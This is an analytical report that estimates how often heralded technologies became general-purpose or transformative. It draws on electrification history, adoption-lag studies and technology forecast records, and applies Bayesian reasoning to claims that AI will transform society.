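The next threshold is much harder to reach. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define a general-purpose technology as a single technology, or a closely related group, that is widely used across most of the economy, keeps improving and enables a cascade of inventions in other industries. For doubtful cases, they use six more detailed characteristics, which they illustrate with electricity.

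| Characteristic | How electricity fits |
|---|---|
| It develops together with a group of supporting technologies | Generators, transformers and transmission lines |
| It makes other inventions possible | Household appliances, computers, machine tools with their own motors |
| Some of those inventions change economic, social or political life | The assembly line made family cars cheap, and cars helped create the suburbs |
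| It has no close substitute | Fast mail could replace some telephone calls, but nothing else could run a computer |
| It has uses across most of the economy | A power cut stops most of a city's activity |
| It starts out crude | Early generators powered lights, small motors and streetcars |

The fourth characteristic rules out the felt-tipped pen, since people could write with something else.

The same three economists listed 24 general-purpose technologies in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*.

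| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Prehistory and antiquity | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to the 16th century | The water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | The steam engine, the factory system, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity |
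| 20th century | The motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the Internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Other scholars would choose different technologies. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, Mokyr (2006) asks why the list includes ships and the wheel but not the screw, the ball bearing or the pulley, which are part of countless machines. Mokyr also doubts that "factory production" is definite enough to count as a technique. Bekar and colleagues reply that general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree, so there will always be borderline cases. They also report that some scholars accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: the steam engine, electricity and, less certainly, information technology.

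The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas question whether even electricity was a general-purpose technology. They studied American patents and found that later inventors cited electrical patents less often, and across a narrower range of industries, than one would expect of such a technology. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventor of a radio or a washing machine has no reason to cite a patent on electricity, which seems right. But they also hold that evidence can prove that a technology is general-purpose and can hardly ever prove that it isn't, because further research might find what earlier research missed. If so, the list of general-purpose technologies will tend to grow as people study more candidates.

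### Where "transformative AI" comes from

The highest threshold is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is the one used in the usual definition of transformative AI. That definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a blog post giving background to Open Philanthropy's plan to make the risks of AI a priority. The post defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition about as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more so. Karnofsky had asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether AI could match them.

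Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop another technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
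- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The condition about jobs describes the arrival of a technology rather than a change in society, because an AI system could meet it on the day its makers finished testing it, before any employer had used it. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expects anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the simpler one too. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether transformative AI exists.

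Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the definition imagine too small a change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. He also considers the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, usually associated with electricity and computers, much smaller changes than the first.

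The comparison with electricity is less clear than the chart suggests. Much of the rise in incomes and life expectancy that followed the industrial revolution came after 1870, when electricity and engines were spreading, and a chart can't show which of these developments caused it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* also objects that it is far from obvious what advances "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Still, the definition is clearly meant to exclude a technology that matters only as much as the computer has mattered so far.

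### The four best forecasts of 1967

Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts show that a technology can arrive without transforming society. The judges in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* gave their top ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers. All four technologies arrived, and the table gives this report's judgment of how far each one went toward transforming society.

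| Forecast | Large market | Wide daily use | General-purpose technology | On the scale of the industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap worldwide communication | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Internet | No |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Many uses for lasers | Yes | Yes, mostly unnoticed | Yes, on a broad definition | No |

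Business computers are the clearest case. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, so Kahn and Wiener were writing partway through the change. The American think tank ITIF (2018) reports that computers, the Internet and smartphones have accounted for more than half of American productivity growth since the late twentieth century. It cites a study that attributed 30% of the growth from 1899 to 1941 to electricity and the internal combustion engine combined.

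These figures do not show that computers mattered more than electricity. ITIF thinks the 30% is probably too low, because the historical data cover only some of the effects. The size of the total increase also matters, since half of a small increase can be less than a third of a large one. Kay points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that productivity in the United States and most other developed countries rose less in the roughly 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before.

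The forecast about communication is harder to classify because it describes a service rather than a machine. Muehlhauser quotes the full forecast as "inexpensive high-capacity, worldwide, regional, and local (home and business) communication", perhaps by satellites, lasers and "light pipes". Light pipes, now called optical fibres, carry most of the world's data. Cheap telephone calls alone might have satisfied the forecast, but they would not have been a general-purpose technology. The network people built supports banking, shopping, entertainment and office work, and the 2005 list includes it as the Internet.

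Satellite television passed the two lower thresholds easily. DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, had sales of about $33 billion in 2014. But satellite television failed the test of having no close substitute, because most viewers could get much the same programmes by cable, by aerial or, later, over the Internet. It also led to few inventions outside broadcasting.

Lasers are the most instructive of the four because they suggest that even a general-purpose technology may not transform society in the sense used here. Bekar and colleagues call lasers general-purpose because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them and many later inventions depend on them. Yet lasers didn't disrupt the economy as electricity did. Bekar and colleagues say this is because factories, shops and hospitals could use lasers without reorganising much.

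Three of these four predicted innovations became general-purpose technologies, but this is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. Judges rated these four highest out of a hundred, with the benefit of hindsight. The four also overlap, since lasers send the data through the optical fibres.

### What share became general-purpose

Nobody seems to have calculated what share of heralded technologies became general-purpose, so this report estimates it by dividing the number of general-purpose technologies that have emerged since 1960 by the number of technologies on the scored lists. Both numbers are uncertain.

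The lowest reasonable count of technologies that became general-purpose after 1960 is one. Scholars who accept only steam, electricity and information technology arrive at this count because they treat computers and the Internet as a single case. A middle count is four: the computer, the Internet, biotechnology and the laser. Engineers built the first computers in the 1940s, but the computer belongs here because it became general-purpose after 1960. The economists who left the laser off their 2005 list later accepted it.

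The highest count, eight, adds lean production, nanotechnology, robots and AI. All four are open to doubt. Lean production is a way of organising work, and Bekar and colleagues describe nanotechnology and robotisation as still emerging. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, the US National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. The market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, its most hyped products, was still far below $5 billion several years after 2015.

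Opinion has shifted towards counting AI as a general-purpose technology. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, said it was too early to call them one, partly because nobody could yet tell what their spillover effects would be. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI now meets all the usual conditions, including enabling inventions in fields such as medicine and manufacturing.

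Kahn and Wiener's list contains 100 heralded technologies, and Japan's first five surveys contain 4,320 topics, many of them repeats. If each technology appeared about four times, which is only a guess, the surveys covered roughly 1,000 different technologies.

| Heralded technologies | If one became general-purpose | If four did | If eight did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Kahn and Wiener's list) | 1% | 4% | 8% |
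| About 1,000 (Japan's topics without repeats) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 4,320 (all of Japan's topics) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The share of heralded technologies that transformed society ranges from one in several thousand to about one in twelve. It depends more on the choice of list than on the count of general-purpose technologies, because some lists divide technology more finely than others. Most of Japan's topics could never have become general-purpose, even if they succeeded. A drug that stops cancer from spreading would save many lives but would not change how factories work. By contrast, "Pervasive business use of computers" is about as broad as the entries on the list of 24.

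The top row is therefore the better guide to claims that a broad technology will change everything, and it suggests a rate of a few per cent. The share is higher among technologies that arrived. If four of Kahn and Wiener's 45 successes became general-purpose, the share is about 9%. The lowest and highest counts give 2% and 18%.

These figures generously assume that the list included every general-purpose technology. The four best-rated forecasts cover computers, lasers and, loosely, the Internet, but the case that the list included biotechnology, nanotechnology or lean production is weaker. Excluding any that Kahn and Wiener missed would lower the rate.

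The share would be higher if a forecast counted whenever it was part of something transformative. A single general-purpose technology can make many forecasts come true, and about nine of Kahn and Wiener's successes were in computing and communication. Counting all nine as parts of the computer or the Internet, and adding lasers, would bring the share to 10% of the list and 22% of the arrivals. This is too generous for satellite television and probably for some of the others, but it is a reasonable upper limit by this standard.

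The estimate is also little help in judging whether forecasters can predict which technologies will transform society. Bekar and colleagues write that people recognized early that biotechnology and nanotechnology might become general-purpose technologies, but did not foresee this for the computer and the Internet, which inventors had built for narrower purposes. Funk similarly found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion in 2015 that had never been on MIT Technology Review's list, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion).

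### Whether one technology deserves the credit

Some historians would reject this kind of count, because no technology transforms society alone. Field argues that the crucial invention for commercial electric power was the steam turbine, not the dynamo, which engineers had been developing for decades. He doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one category.

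Bekar and colleagues agree with Field that it is a mistake to identify electricity with the dynamo or any other single machine. They instead count the whole body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute electricity, which grew for centuries and has no definite starting date. On Field's other point, they reply that economists also group very different firms together as monopolies, and learn something by doing so.

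Electricity's effect on factories shows why the grouping has to be loose. *Engines of Power* (2021) explains that most of the productivity gains came only after factories gave each machine its own electric motor, a change that also required better machine tools. The economic historian Paul David calls this a "confluence with other streams of innovation". Neither electricity nor the new tools would have had the same effect alone.

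One way to assign credit is to imagine removing a technology and letting people use the next best thing. Bekar and colleagues try this with electricity and find that many modern products would disappear altogether. The test is useful, but it can give several technologies full credit for the same change. The Internet, for example, depends on both electricity and computers, so the test credits each with all of it. In this report, a change owed to a technology is therefore only one that would not have happened without it, or not nearly to the same extent. Transformative technologies can still be counted this way, but their separate contributions can't be added up.

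The objection has more force at the highest threshold. Mokyr reports that *Economic Transformations* describes steam power as the only general-purpose technology of 1760 to 1830 and a relatively minor factor in the industrial revolution. If so, not even the steam engine set off a change on that scale. No technology heralded since 1960 has done so either. But that record is weaker evidence against transformative AI than it first appears, because the threshold may be too high for almost any single technology in history.

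Karnofsky's definition partly allows for this. It requires AI to set off the transition or be its most significant driver, even if other causes contribute. One of his conditions is met if AI is able to develop the technology that brings about the transition, even if it hasn't done so.

### Predicting the effects

A forecaster who is right about a technology may still be wrong about its effects. Wise checked American predictions from 1890 to 1940 and found that those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions were correct, so the success rate for effects alone must have been even lower.

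This is unsurprising, since a prediction about effects usually depends on more things going right. The technology has to work, people have to want it at the price, and they have to respond as the forecaster imagined.

Kay takes automated grocery and department stores as an example from Kahn and Wiener's work. In the late 1990s, he wrote that they were technically feasible, "but we don't want them." Shops have since installed self-service tills, and Amazon opened its first till-free shop to the public in 2018, though it later closed many such shops. Far more customers wanted to avoid going to a shop than wanted an automated one.

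In the same article, Kay called internet shopping "a rather minor novelty" compared with the cars, aeroplanes, electricity and clean water that people gained between 1860 and 1960. He may still be right by that standard, but he underestimated online shopping at a time when people could already buy books that way. It later passed the thresholds of a large market and wide daily use.

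## The years between a working technology and its effect on society

American factories used electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity surged. A technology with a lag that long can look like a disappointment for decades and still change how people work. Lags also distort success rates, because a technology that needs another ten years counts the same today as one that will never matter.

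### The electric motor in factories

Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

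At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners later adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and finally "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

Unit drive brought the largest gains, most of which had little to do with saving energy. With no heavy shafts to hold up, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, and one department could rearrange its equipment without stopping the others.

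| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1900 | less than 5% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

The 1889 share follows from Devine's horsepower figures. The 1900 share comes from a 1990 article by Paul David, which Pethokoukis (2023) discusses in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The last two shares are from David and Wright (2003), *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

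David and Wright also report that, for about three decades, factory output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

### What held the motors back

David's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam-driven factory makes an item for $10 in wages and fuel. An electric factory would make it for $8, plus $3 to pay off the new building. Someone starting from nothing would choose electricity, because a new steam-driven factory would also have to be paid off. But the owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so the owner keeps the steam engine and spends $10 an item instead of $11.

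Electricity was also expensive until utilities built large central power stations and connected them over wider areas. Prices fell substantially from about 1914, partly because state regulation largely freed utilities from the control of town governments, which allowed investors to finance regional networks.

Skills were also scarce. Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive in principle long before it was common, but somebody had to work out the details for each kind of factory. David argues that this work gradually produced enough architects and electrical engineers who knew how to design an electric factory. Pethokoukis adds that learning and new investment can lower measured productivity for a time, because a company pays for them before it has more to sell.

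Events outside technology also affected the timing. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers now had more reason to organise work carefully and keep experienced staff. David and Wright treat this as a largely separate cause that happened to coincide with electrification. If they are right, the motor was only one cause of the productivity surge, and the roughly forty-year wait depended partly on circumstances unrelated to electricity.

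David published his article when economists were puzzled by how little computers seemed to have raised productivity. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far from Edison's light bulb as one in 1990 was from the first microprocessor, so it was too soon to be disappointed. American productivity growth did pick up later in the 1990s, which counts in favor of the comparison, though a forecast that gives no date is hard to prove wrong.

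### Lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. It covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. An earlier version (2008) gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single case.

Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so the economists work it out from the shape of its growth. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, present a simple form of the method:

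y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of what a country produces with the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant a moves the whole curve up or down, so it reflects how heavily the country uses the technology. The last term depends on how many years the country has used the technology. It rises by 0.69c between the first year and the second, but by only 0.05c between the twentieth and the twenty-first. If growth is still slowing sharply many decades after the invention, the country probably started late.

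Fink and colleagues applied the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
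| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have shortened by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so they halve about every 62 years. Comin and Hobijn found that this speed-up ran through the whole two centuries, beginning long before the digital revolution. Solar power and electric cars don't fit the trend. Both needed decades of falling costs before many people would buy them, and the length of the lag depends on which invention it is measured from. Electric cars were on American streets around 1900, but Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype of 1973.

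The very short lags at the bottom of the table probably exaggerate how much lags have shrunk. The 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. They also end in 2023, only 14 years after 4G was invented, so the average leaves out countries that get it later, which would lengthen it. The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but its two examples, 3G and 4G, have lags of seven and two years.

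The economists chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. The 41-year average wait therefore applies only to technologies that did spread, and it can't be used to estimate how many will.

A country's adoption lag does not include the time its society takes to change. The United States was among the first countries to have electricity, so its lag was close to zero, but its factories still took until the 1920s to reorganise. Countries that adopt a technology late may also not catch up in how much they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The gap narrows over time. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed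 since 1925 than for older ones.

### Two dates for each technology

In Japan's later surveys, experts estimate two dates, when a technology will be established and when society will use it. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, those dates were 2023 and 2032 for the drug against cancer metastasis, a gap of nine years. Yokoo also cites cheap, large thin-film solar cells with an efficiency of at least 20%, which the experts expected to be established by 2019 and in general use by 2027, eight years later.

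Expected lags were much shorter two surveys later. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) lists two expected dates, one for a working technology and one for its use, for 25 of the topics that the experts surveyed considered most important or in which they thought Japan was most competitive. The gaps range from one to four years and average exactly two. For example, the experts expected that farm robots able to replace people would work by 2026 and be in use by 2029. The longest gap, from 2029 to 2033, was for a new generation of power semiconductors.

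The 2010 and 2019 surveys measured different stages, so they don't show that Japan's experts became far more optimistic about society. In 2019, NISTEP defined social realisation as the point at which people *can* use a technology as a product or service, a stage this report calls practical use and counts as arrival. The two years are therefore the expected wait between a working technique and a product that someone can obtain, whereas the dates of 2027 and 2032 referred to general use. Neither survey included a question about when the technology would change society.

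All these lags are forecasts, and nobody has yet compared them with what happened. The experts also seem less sure about the date of social use. In the tenth survey, Yokoo and Koshiba found that respondents who saw their colleagues' answers changed their own most often on questions about social use and about distant dates.

The 2019 results give some idea of what the experts thought would cause the delay. NISTEP listed the ten topics for which respondents most often said that new legal rules were necessary to make the technology work. For all ten, more respondents said that society would need new rules to use the technology. The difference was largest for flying cars and drones that carry people in cities, where 64% said new rules were necessary to make the technology work and 80% said they were necessary for its use.

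### Telling "not yet" from "never"

A count made too early understates how many technologies will succeed. These invented numbers illustrate by how much. Suppose that of every 100 heralded technologies, 10 come into wide use within ten years, 30 within twenty, 50 within thirty and 60 within forty, and that the other 40 never do. In 2020 a researcher checks four lists of 100 technologies each.

| Year of the list | Age in 2020 | In wide use by 2020 |
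|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 40 years | 60 |
| 1990 | 30 years | 50 |
| 2000 | 20 years | 30 |
| 2010 | 10 years | 10 |
| All four | | 150 of 400 |

The researcher finds a success rate of 37.5%, although 60% of the technologies will eventually succeed. The forecasters also seem to have got worse with every decade, even though all four lists are equally good.

Giving the rate at a fixed age removes both errors. All 400 technologies are at least ten years old, and 40 of them (10%) were in wide use within ten years. Only the three older lists can be judged at twenty years, and 90 of their 300 technologies (30%) were in wide use by then. Someone who repeats the count in 2040 will still find 30% within twenty years, but the share adopted so far will no longer be 37.5%.

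Rates by age also show how much a delay reduces a technology's chance of eventual success. In this example, 70 of 100 technologies are not in wide use after twenty years, but 30 of those 70 will be eventually, a chance of 43%. After thirty years, 50 are still not in wide use and 10 of them will be eventually, a chance of 20%. The chance falls as the delay grows, but it takes a long time to approach zero.

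Assessors judged 64% of the topics in Japan's first survey at least partially realised after 18 years, 69% after 33 years and 72% after 38. If they applied the same standard each time, about a fifth of the topics still unrealised at 18 years were at least partially realised over the next twenty. The standard may have changed, though, since the second survey's total fell between assessments.

A long delay doesn't prove that a technology will never arrive, but the reason for the delay can help us judge whether it will. An international network based on ISDN is very unlikely to appear now, because the internet does the same job. A drug that stops cancer from spreading is still wanted and researchers are still looking for one, so "not yet" is a fairer grade than "never". The 30% of Japanese topics that stayed unrealised probably include many that other technologies have made unnecessary and many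 that people are still pursuing.

Judging whether a technology transformed society takes even longer than judging whether it arrived, because the social change lags behind the arrival. If other technologies took as long as the electric motor, it would still be too early in 2026 to judge those that arrived after the mid-1980s. The estimate that a few per cent of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list became general-purpose technologies could therefore still rise, although the list is almost sixty years old and most of the innovations on it have had plenty of time.

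### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread only as fast as institutions adapt to it, however fast the technology improves. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea of AI as an autonomous superintelligence that escapes the usual constraints.

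"AI as Normal Technology" separates three activities: inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those applications. Each has its own speed, so rapid progress in methods doesn't imply rapid adoption. Electric motors, for example, already worked in 1883 but spread slowly. The activities are harder to separate for a chatbot, because a company can put a better model into an existing product and millions of people can use it the same day.

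They next argue that test scores are poor evidence of economic usefulness. Benchmarks and exams measure progress in methods, and a system that passes a law exam may still be unable to run a law firm. This is a good reason not to use test scores to predict when society will change, but it doesn't show that the change will be slow.

The argument depends most on the premise that adoption trails capability by decades in areas where mistakes are serious. Hospitals, courts and banks have to satisfy regulators, reorganise their staff and decide who is responsible for errors. The premise fits the history of electricity and the Japanese experts' views on new rules. It is less convincing for unregulated work that is easy to check. Programmers can test code before they use it, and by late 2026 coding tools were among the year's biggest commercial successes in AI.

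Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" (the phrase is from Narayanan's slides). They want governments to make society more resilient and encourage adoption.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This reasoning holds, because an extraordinary technology that has to pass through the same hospitals and courts as an ordinary one would also be expected to start slowly. Early adoption figures therefore can't show which kind of technology AI is.

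Another reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, interprets Narayanan as expecting steady progress over the next few decades towards systems that can substitute for people in much of their work. On that reading, the outcome could be larger than the industrial revolution, and the two sides disagree mainly about dates. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should lower confidence that AI will transform society by 2030 far more than confidence that it ever will.

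### How far AI escapes the old causes of delay

Unlike electricity, AI requires little new equipment from its users. Factory owners had to replace buildings, while most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. In late 1886, four years after Edison began selling power, American cities had about 250 of Frank Sprague's motors, the first reliable ones of more than one horsepower. More than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT.

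That is about one person in eight, which is extraordinarily fast adoption for any technology. The comparison makes AI look better than it should, though, because trying a chatbot is free and requires no commitment. In a later guide to their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that instant access to AI tools doesn't bring instant integration into work. The Economist's figures support them: only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services in August 2024. That figure is more than two years old, and business use has grown since, but it shows how far companies can lag behind their own employees.

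In David's account, too, getting motors was only part of the difficulty. The larger gains came when owners rearranged the factory instead of just attaching a motor to the old shafts. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the owner who kept the old shafts. For AI, rearranging the factory might mean redesigning how an insurer handles a claim from start to finish, instead of helping each clerk write letters faster. The number of AI users doesn't show how many organisations have made changes of this kind.

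National productivity figures don't settle whether AI will transform society. Between 1889 and 1919, electric motors grew from almost none of factory power to half of it, while factory productivity grew slowly. Someone who judged electricity by those figures in 1915 would have badly underestimated it. But productivity would also have grown slowly if the motor had never become important, so weak figures are poor evidence for or against AI. A surge across nearly all industries, like that of the 1920s, would be much stronger evidence of transformation than gains in software alone.

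The most interesting reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may do part of the work of its own adoption. Electrification was delayed until a generation of architects and engineers had gained experience. An AI system that can connect itself to a company's old software, rewrite its procedures and train its staff could do so in thousands of companies at once. No earlier general-purpose technology could help with its own adoption in this way, so AI's lag may be shorter than the historical ones.

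How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an industry would need twenty years to absorb AI, twelve for redesign, programming and training, and eight for safety trials, new laws and disputes over liability. If AI did the first group of tasks ten times faster and the two groups could not overlap, the lag would fall to about nine years. Even faster AI could not bring it below eight unless legislators and regulators also changed how they work.

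## Turning the rate into a discount on a claim

Only a few per cent of the technologies on Kahn and Wiener's list became general-purpose, so a listener has reason to start with a low probability that AI will transform society. Evidence about AI can change that probability substantially. If the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, a starting probability of 2% becomes 17%, and one of 10% becomes 53%.

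### The argument from past disappointments

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a heralded technology.
2. Only a small share of heralded technologies transformed society.
3. The probability that AI will transform society should therefore start near that share.

The premise about AI is easy to accept. A 1964 forecast included "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and in 1992 Japan's experts expected AI that mimics human thought by 2017. AI is already in wide use, unlike human hibernation, which was also on the scored lists. A listener can therefore start from the technologies that arrived instead of the whole list, which raises the share that transformed society from about 4% to about 9% on the middle count for Kahn and Wiener.

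The premise that the share is small depends on what "transformed" means. If it means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, the share since 1960 is zero, though that doesn't make the probability zero. If the true rate were 3%, a list of 100 independent technologies would contain no successes about one time in twenty. Kahn and Wiener's items depended on one another, so the lack of successes on their list is even weaker evidence against a rate of 3%.

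The conclusion holds as long as "start" means what Kahneman meant by an anchor. For someone who knows only that a technology is heralded, the best estimate is the share of heralded technologies that transformed society. But anyone who hears a claim about AI in 2026 knows more than that, and the argument doesn't cover how to use the additional information.

### How evidence moves the starting probability

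Bayes' rule does cover it, and is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the technologies that transformed society had found uses in most industries within twenty years, and that 9% of the others had too. Evidence that a technology had done this would have a likelihood ratio of 10. A starting probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which would become 10 to 9, or about 53%. A starting probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, which would become 10 to 49, or about 17%.

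| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | With a ratio of 10 | With a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 34% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 51% |
| 4% | 11% | 29% | 68% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 85% |

If a company's founder puts the chance of transformation at 90%, a listener who started at 2% and saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 ends up at 17%, a discount of 73 percentage points. A listener who started at 10% and saw the same evidence ends up at 53%, a discount of 37 points. The two listeners agree about the evidence, so most of a public disagreement about AI could in principle come from different base rates.

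Some impressive facts have a ratio close to 1. CFG grants that blockchain, virtual reality and the metaverse attracted enormous excitement and investment before falling short of predictions. If excited investors are about as common around failures as around successes, their excitement should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a technology will succeed.

Multiplying the ratios is also valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Three news reports about the same laboratory test are one piece of evidence. A listener who counted each report as a separate ratio of 10 would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise their estimated probability from 2% to 95%.

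### What heralding itself is worth

The fact that people herald a technology is evidence about whether it will transform society. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 10 will transform society. Forecasters herald 200 of the 1,000, including 8 of those 10.

| | Will transform society | Won't | Total | Share that will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heralded | 8 | 192 | 200 | 4% |
| Not heralded | 2 | 798 | 800 | 0.25% |
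| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

A heralded technology has a 4% chance of transforming society, four times the rate for technologies in general and sixteen times the rate for those that nobody heralded. These forecasters are good at their job, but 96% of the technologies they herald still fail to transform society because so few technologies do. A high failure rate among heralded technologies is therefore compatible with real foresight.

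How much heralding raises a technology's chance of transforming society depends on how selective the forecasters are and how many transformative technologies they miss. If they heralded 800 technologies and caught only 8 of the 10 transformative ones, a heralded technology's chance would fall to 1%, the same as any other's. The same would happen if they heralded 200 but caught only 2. Real forecasters miss important technologies, as MIT Technology Review's editors did with smartphones.

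The 4% share is for *heralded* technologies, so it already takes the heralding into account. It would be a mistake to start there and go higher because so many people are announcing that AI will change everything.

### Three claims that need different discounts

"AI will change everything" usually combines claims about what AI will be able to do, when, and what will happen to society. Each kind of claim has its own track record.

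| Claim | Closest record | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reach some ability | Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts, by 2000 | about 80% |
| AI will reach it close to a stated date | Mullins's long-range technology forecasts | 37% |
| Society will change as much as it did with computers | All of Kahn and Wiener's list | 1% to 8% |
| Society will change as much as in the industrial revolution | Technologies heralded since 1960 | none so far |

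One person can consistently hold very different probabilities for these claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives AI a 60% chance of ever reaching some ability and a 30% chance of reaching it by 2035. If reaching it would eventually transform society in 40% of cases, the chance of transformation with no deadline is 24%. If AI reaching the ability by 2035 would also transform society by then in only 10% of cases, the chance of transformation by 2035 is 3%. A reader who hears only the 60% or only the 3% will badly misjudge what this person thinks.

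The claims are also linked, so the discounts can't just be taken from separate rows of the table. The 9% of arrivals that became general-purpose came from a pool of technologies like lasers and satellite television. That figure is a poor estimate of what would happen if AI could do almost any job as well as a person and for less money, since that ability would very likely transform society, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it would take decades. For a claim that ambitious, most of the doubt is about whether AI will reach the ability at all. AI may already have a more modest ability, such as writing better business letters, and then nearly all the doubt is about whether it matters much.

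### Mistakes in applying the rates

The easiest mistake is to multiply an arrival rate by an on-time rate, which discounts the claim twice for non-arrival. In Mullins's collection, 56% of the forecast events had happened by 2018, and 36% had happened inside the window around their date. Multiplying the two gives 20%, but the 36% already counts events that never happened as failures. The correct figure to multiply by 56% is the share of *arrivals* that were on time, which is 36/56, or about 64%, and the result is the original 36%.

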